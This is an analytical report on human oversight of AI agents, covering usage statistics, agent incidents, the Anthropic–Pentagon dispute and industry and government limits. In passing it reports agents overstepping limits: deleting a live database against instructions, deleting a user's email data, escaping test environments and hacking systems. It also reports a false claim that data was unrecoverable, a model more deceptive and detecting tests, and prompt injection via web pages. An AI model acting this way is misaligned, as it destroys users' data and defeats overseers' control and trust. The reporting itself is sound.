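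Approving a purchase takes one tap, and the harm from a bad purchase is easy to trace, since a customer whose agent buys the wrong sofa will notice and want a refund. The incentive argument therefore predicts that the companies will keep asking for approval, whereas the racing argument might have predicted that one of them would stop. OpenAI's gradual release of Dots is weaker evidence of caution. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the limited launch by the computing power that Dots use and the wish to learn how people use them.

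### What the terms forbid

AI developers also restrict high-stakes uses in their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, employment, insurance, medicine and law enforcement. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in fields such as law and health care before they become final. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that this requirement applies to consumer-facing products, not to dealings between businesses.

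As written, these terms would keep a loan officer in every bank that uses the models. But a term that requires "review" doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend or what they must read, and the model's maker usually can't see whether any review took place. A bank could therefore comply by providing only nominal oversight. To enforce the terms, the maker would also have to discipline a paying customer, which could switch to a rival's model or to one with downloadable weights.

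### How people use their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed usage figures, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat.

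The long runs grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause. Users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. This supports the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy depends on people's decisions as well as its capability.

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones:

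| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code needs no manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (after 750 sessions) |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

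The figures only partly support that. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct the agent in only about 3% of runs. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but a user who doesn't interrupt may be either satisfied or not watching.

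The most experienced users are unusual as well. The approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Tracking the same users over time would show more clearly whether people become more trusting with experience or the cautious ones stop using the agent.

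Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

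These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Claude classified the calls and sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement, so the true share may be lower than 73%. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the results later. It also can't always tell real use from a test, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, and the published averages don't show whether a person approved them. The remaining autonomy would be fairly harmless if people approved all of these actions, but not if they all fell within the 27% of calls with no person involved. Reversible actions can also do serious harm, since a loan refusal that is later reversed can still cost someone a house.

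Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code before anyone relies on it and restore an old version if it fails. A doctor can't test a prescription that way, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in medicine, law or finance may take much more effort. The study is therefore much better evidence of how programmers behave than of how hospitals will.

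Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who uses an agent that much has many more actions to approve than an occasional user, and so has more reason to stop approving them one by one.

### Agents that organisations build for themselves

Organisations that build their own agents give them less freedom. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in real or pilot use, in fields including banking and health care. Where builders reported how many steps these agents took before a person intervened, 68% of the agents took no more than about ten, and 47% took fewer than five.

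Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed their agent's sequence of tasks in advance. For instance, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with automatic checks on its output.

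Only 60 builders answered the question about steps. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one came largely from conferences, online courses and the researchers' professional networks. The number of steps is also a rough measure of freedom. An agent that searches 50 documents before checking with a person is less dangerous than one that makes a single bank transfer.

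The builders' reasons matter more for a forecast than the exact percentage. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of them, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams kept people involved mainly because the agents made mistakes that automated checks could not catch. By this report's definitions, that is closer to non-adoption than to restraint, and better agents would weaken the reason for keeping people involved. Pan and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. Their interviews show that teams chose it deliberately, but not whether they would still do so with a more reliable agent.

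Ready-made agents for businesses can be freer than this. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information and comments from a few of the developers. They rated each from level 1 to level 5 on the scale of user roles described at the start of this report:

- Ordinary chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, waiting for the user after each set of actions.
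- Agents that operate a web browser worked at levels 4 and 5. Some asked for approval only at risky steps such as logins and payments.
- Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, because an event such as a new email could start them with no person involved.

The person who sets up a HubSpot agent decides whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. But an agent that starts automatically when a customer record changes can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop agents in four of the 30 products they examined, including HubSpot's, even though these agents could act alone.

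Outsiders can't easily judge whether this freedom is safe. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Companies may have run tests they didn't publish, but a hospital choosing between two agents can seldom compare how often each does something harmful, so developers gain little business by being careful.

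### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies know their agents best and have the most to gain from letting them work alone. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions probably fell both because staff supervised less and because the agent needed less help, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

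Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Roughly one change in eight had no such help. Steering can mean telling an agent what to build, so a person may have steered a change without reading the finished code, and the 88% is therefore not an approval rate. The figure also measures what the agents could not yet do alone, which makes it better evidence of their capability than of the company's restraint.

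Code review is the next task to pass from people to agents. Programmers normally submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague must approve before it joins the main program. Anthropic now sells an agent that can give that approval, under a policy the customer writes. In *Claude Approvals*, software engineer Mawer (2026) supports the idea but objects to the permissive version of the starter policy because it doesn't protect the files that contain agents' instructions. One agent could then rewrite those instructions, and another could approve the change. Mawer proposes letting automated checks add human reviewers but never remove them.

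This matters beyond software because the same companies build the models that hospitals and armies use. Pistillo and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff already read very few of the transcripts that its monitors flag. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By December, the European Commission was planning formal investigations, according to Reuters.

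### What changed after agents destroyed data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to make any more changes without permission. According to his posts, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also produced a false message that the data could not be recovered.

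Replit's chief executive apologised. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode that let the agent plan without changing anything. But two months later, it released a new version of the agent that could work for up to 200 minutes without supervision.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted some of her data, according to Axios. She said that she had told it to confirm before acting, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own machines, so no company can tighten the settings on every copy.

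Lemkin and Yue both believed their agents would wait for their approval, but they had only asked for this in a written instruction, which a model may fail to follow, especially late in a long task. Human approval is a much stronger safeguard when other software enforces it, because the deletion can't run until someone approves it.

A failure at Amazon led to more human review. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service two months earlier, interrupting it for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer whose permissions were too broad, and denied that the AI was at fault. But it began to require a second person's review before anyone could access live systems. Amazon may have accepted the delay this review causes because it bore much of the harm from the failure.

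Publicly reported failures are a small and skewed sample, since a company that loses its own data has little reason to announce it. Other known weaknesses led to less change. In 2025 researchers showed that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could be made to follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. At the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues still described Comet as working on its own once a user had started it.

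### Decision or habit

Human approval is disappearing both through habit and by decision. Claude Code users are slowly making more use of automatic approval, apparently out of habit, as thousands of them separately lose patience with a question they nearly always answer "yes". OpenAI chose to adopt auto-review and explained its decision publicly. Defaults are somewhere in between. Since 18 November 2026, Dots have been available to the staff of eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers unless an administrator opts out, so a firm can acquire autonomous agents without anyone there deciding to.

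Once people approve an agent's requests out of habit, a company can also reasonably conclude that the agent should ask less often. Meta's executives made this argument for Muse, and Anthropic uses a similar one against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic thinks regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Both companies benefit commercially from this argument, but the research on approval fatigue supports it.

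Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 0.8%, or eight, are irreversible. Nobody can carefully review 1,000 requests a day, but most people can review eight. If software picks out the right eight, the person has more control than if they had to review all 1,000, and the agent is not fully autonomous in any sense that matters. If the software misses one irreversible action in 20, about one every two or three days goes through without review. The safety of this arrangement depends on that error rate, so customers need to know it before they can rely on the arrangement.

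In high-stakes work, it also matters who decides whether an agent needs human approval to act. A programmer who turns off approval mostly risks their own project, but a hospital clerk who does so puts patients at risk, perhaps without the hospital's knowledge. If only an administrator can change the setting, the decision is at least the hospital's, and a court or regulator has someone to hold responsible.

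The usage data don't show how much protection has been lost, because they record approvals and interruptions but not the harm these prevented. An approver who rejects one request in 1,000 may be stopping the only dangerous one or may be clicking at random. Companies could test how carefully users review requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake one that a careful person would refuse, and counting how many users approve it. If most users approve it, removing manual approval would reduce safety only slightly. If most refuse it, the 40% of sessions that experienced users run without manual approval are more dangerous than they appear.

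## What happened when AI companies' limits were tested

AI companies forbid some high-stakes uses of their models, but a company gives up little for such a limit until an important customer wants it removed. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to remove these limits from all its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up two of them, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

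### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Anthropic let the military use its models in more ways than commercial customers could, including for offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical way to enforce either limit, because once it had delivered a model, it couldn't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government did not dispute this, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

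In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

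A raid in Venezuela on 3 January, in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, made the talks harder. The forces had used Claude in the operation. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had afterwards raised concerns about the use of Claude, but Anthropic denied this. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used its tools.

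On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

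The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The negotiations continued. On 2 March Michael had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

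The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### The government's reasons

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that an AI model is a black box, and that its maker could disable it or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned the use of its product in one operation, and had become hostile in the press.

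The complaint about approving operations came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a software company's permission. Officials also told Axios that arguing with a supplier over individual uses was unworkable.

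The Pentagon presented the dispute as a matter of principle, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and soldiers who rely on a model need to know that it will work. But Anthropic had stated its limits before anyone depended on its models, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The principle could justify ending the contract, but it is harder to see how it justified barring other companies from trading with Anthropic.

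### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It was also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work, and Lin found those discussions inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

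The other designation rested on a 2018 procurement law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It called the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage the military's AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

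On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the law's broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

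The two courts drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025, for example, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of their prompts. Lin noted that they were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The appeals court thought refusals of this kind supported the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail when it was needed. Anthropic couldn't reach models it had already delivered, but this didn't reassure the majority, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

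Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the word does not cover a supplier that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

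Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the label it upheld remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

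### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, as incompatible with democratic values even where it is still legal. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted.

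Anthropic's refusal to sign counts as unilateral restraint because it gave up a valuable customer over the danger to soldiers and civilians. Signing would have kept that customer, however badly Claude might have performed in a weapon. By contrast, if the Pentagon decided not to use a weapon because it was unreliable, that would be non-adoption. Anthropic's restraint is conditional, however. Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if Claude became reliable enough and the safeguards existed, though his objection to surveillance would remain.

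The two sides were also arguing about a permission, not about a weapon that was ready to use. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, neither limit had yet got in the way of the military's use of Claude. The dispute therefore shows how far the Pentagon would go to keep its options open, but not whether it would remove the officer who approves a strike.

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has reason to give a high estimate because it is suing. But even if the true figure were $2 billion, the penalty for refusing would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, other suppliers considering a similar refusal have to allow for losing much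 more than the contract.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, with different exceptions:

| Company | What it agreed on autonomous weapons | How it could enforce this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it wanted to keep) | No lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Its own safety software, its staff, and the right to end the contract |
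| Google | The model "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly no veto |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported |

xAI accepted first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported its agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth could therefore tell Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

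OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But the weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person in the loop, so the clause may rule out very little.

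Hegseth could also rewrite that directive. OpenAI says this wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not tie the contract to those versions. They seem to be right, because the contract gives a date for the directive only in the sentence about testing, not in the one about human control.

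OpenAI's technical limits are stronger than its written ones. The military may use its models only through the cloud, so the models can't run on a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could pick targets for weapons that stay connected. It could also produce a long list of names for officers to approve in seconds, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did. OpenAI says its safety software and security-cleared staff would catch forbidden uses, but outsiders can't check this.

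These arrangements make the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to understand. By its own account, OpenAI can update the filters on a model while the military is using it, whereas Anthropic could not change its model after delivery. If officials mainly feared interference during a battle, OpenAI's terms should have worried them more. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so it may include protections that outsiders can't see. But the simplest explanation is that the Pentagon cared most about the "all lawful purposes" clause, which OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't. The appeals court also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential.

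Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April, a day after more than 580 employees asked its chief executive to refuse. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* describes the deal's limits as advisory. The deal doesn't define "appropriate" oversight, the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings, and Google can't see how the military uses the model on classified networks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who said Google has no veto over the government's decisions.

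Yet two months earlier, in February, Google had given up a more direct weapons project. It withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop voice control for drone swarms, even though it was advancing. Google said it lacked resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google will sell the military a general-purpose model but preferred not to build the drone controls itself. That distinction protects people only if a general-purpose model is hard to adapt to controlling drones, and coding agents are making such adaptation easier.

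### What the military lost

Until the dispute, Claude was the only advanced AI model on the military's classified systems. Air Force Times (2026) reported that, as the military replaced it, staff went back to doing some data searches by hand in programs such as Excel, and developers lost a widely used coding tool. The data company Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to replace those parts.

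The Pentagon quickly found substitutes. Michael said that it had deployed OpenAI's models within weeks and would add others, according to MeriTalk. On 1 May it announced agreements to put eight companies' technology on its classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

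Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the military but, as far as is known, did not stop it from getting anything it wanted. The refusal may also have made the next one less effective, because Anthropic was the only supplier of its kind in February, and a company that refused now would be one of several. Similarly, Google let its Maven contract expire after about 4,000 employees protested against the work in 2018, and Palantir took it over. According to The Next Web, the original contract was worth a few million dollars, and Palantir's investment in Maven has since grown to $13 billion.

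The refusal may have had indirect effects. Two days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI added wording that explicitly bars intentional surveillance of Americans, but it made no comparable change on weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former judges and retired officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and in June a Senate committee drafted rules for autonomous weapons. The publicity probably helped cause some of this, though Democrats had their own reasons for proposing such rules.

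Mythos, however, is not as easy to replace. Anthropic introduced it in April for defensive cybersecurity, and within days Amodei was discussing cooperation with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A company can more easily resist a customer that can't get its product elsewhere, but that advantage usually lasts only a short time.

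### Pledges that companies made alone

In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google was giving the racing argument as its own reason for dropping a limit. The pledge lasted nearly seven years, while military AI grew from a small market into a large one.

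Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such a commitment made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the change and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

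Anthropic kept one limit at great expense and gave up another in the same month, but the two decisions carried different risks. When it refused the Pentagon, it could expect to lose one customer and go on competing for all the others. If it had paused training, it might have lost its place among the leading companies. Racing models predict that firms will find it hardest to slow down alone when a rival can take a permanent lead, and Kaplan's explanation fits that prediction.

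OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the finished model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to shelve it, and competitors were releasing new models that autumn.

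This is evidence that a company can hold back in the middle of a race. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so holding back also served OpenAI's commercial interest, as the incentive argument would predict. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In simulated workplace tasks, it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but it also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

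Google's withdrawal from the drone contest and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 were internal judgments about a particular product, while the promises that Google and Anthropic abandoned were public and general. A company can decide against one product without much damage, but keeping a general promise means giving up more revenue as the market grows. However, outsiders can't rely on internal judgments in advance, and they usually hear about them only if someone leaks them or the company wants credit. Nobody knows how many models passed a similar review because a company was in a hurry.

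### Attempts to slow down together

Many people in the industry want a rule that binds their rivals as well. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call.

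In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. It would include:

- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block a dangerous training run
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor.

He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

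The charge fits some of these proposals better than others. Suppose that assessments and evaluators cost every company $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. An exemption for small developers could prevent this. The waiting period, by contrast, would first affect the company with the strongest model and give its followers two or three months to catch up. Amodei could benefit from a law and still be right that it would reduce danger. Lawmakers can judge the design of each rule without settling his motives.

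The companies have so far agreed to much weaker measures. Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. A company that fails an audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, which can harm a company, as it did in the Anthropic dispute. The accord does not limit the speed of development, but its audits might help with a later agreement to slow down, since rivals can sustain a slowdown only if each can see that the others are keeping to it.

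The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company that had already arranged outside testing gave up almost nothing by joining, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure.

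### When the government restrained a company

The American government has also held models back. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme to give officials early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

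The withdrawal is strong evidence that a state can stop a leading AI company within days, without a treaty or a new law, though officials can reverse such a decision just as fast. It is weaker evidence about whether the state will use this power wisely. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing scheme, so outsiders can't tell what would lead officials to withdraw a model or let it back on sale.

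In March the government punished Anthropic for restricting a product too much, and in June it restricted the company's products itself. The two actions are partly consistent, because in both the administration insisted that officials should decide how people may use powerful AI. If that is its aim, it may restrain companies when it is worried about their models and still reject any limit on what its own armed forces do with AI.

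### Limits on models and limits on their use

Most of the steps that companies and governments took in 2026 concern how fast developers build models or when they release them. Few concern whether a person must approve what a model does:

| Step | What it limits | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military terms | Use in autonomous weapons and surveillance | The Pentagon changed suppliers |
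| Google's 2018 pledge | Work on weapons and surveillance | Google removed it in 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Development | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | OpenAI released a successor in November |
| Forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Release of two models | The models returned after 19 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | Mostly development | Congress has not enacted it |
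| White House accord | Safety practices, not speed | Too early to judge |
| Paris Call | Testing and incident reports | Too early to judge |

A limit on training new models does not necessarily limit how existing ones are used. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, a hospital could still let an existing agent prescribe without a doctor. The hospital might even become more willing to do so as its staff got used to a model that no longer changed every few months.

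Limits on development and limits on use are still connected, because slower development would leave agents unreliable for longer, and unreliability is the main reason many organisations give for keeping people involved. Amodei's proposed waiting period also comes close to a limit on use, because it would restrict what a new model may do inside the company that built it. When AI companies let one model help build the next, they are themselves deploying agents in high-stakes work.

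AI companies' limits have had no comparable public test in civilian fields. The Pentagon announced that it wanted Anthropic's limits gone, which forced the company to choose publicly whether to keep them. A bank that wants to stop reviewing loans can accept OpenAI's terms and keep human review in name only, so OpenAI may never have to make that choice.
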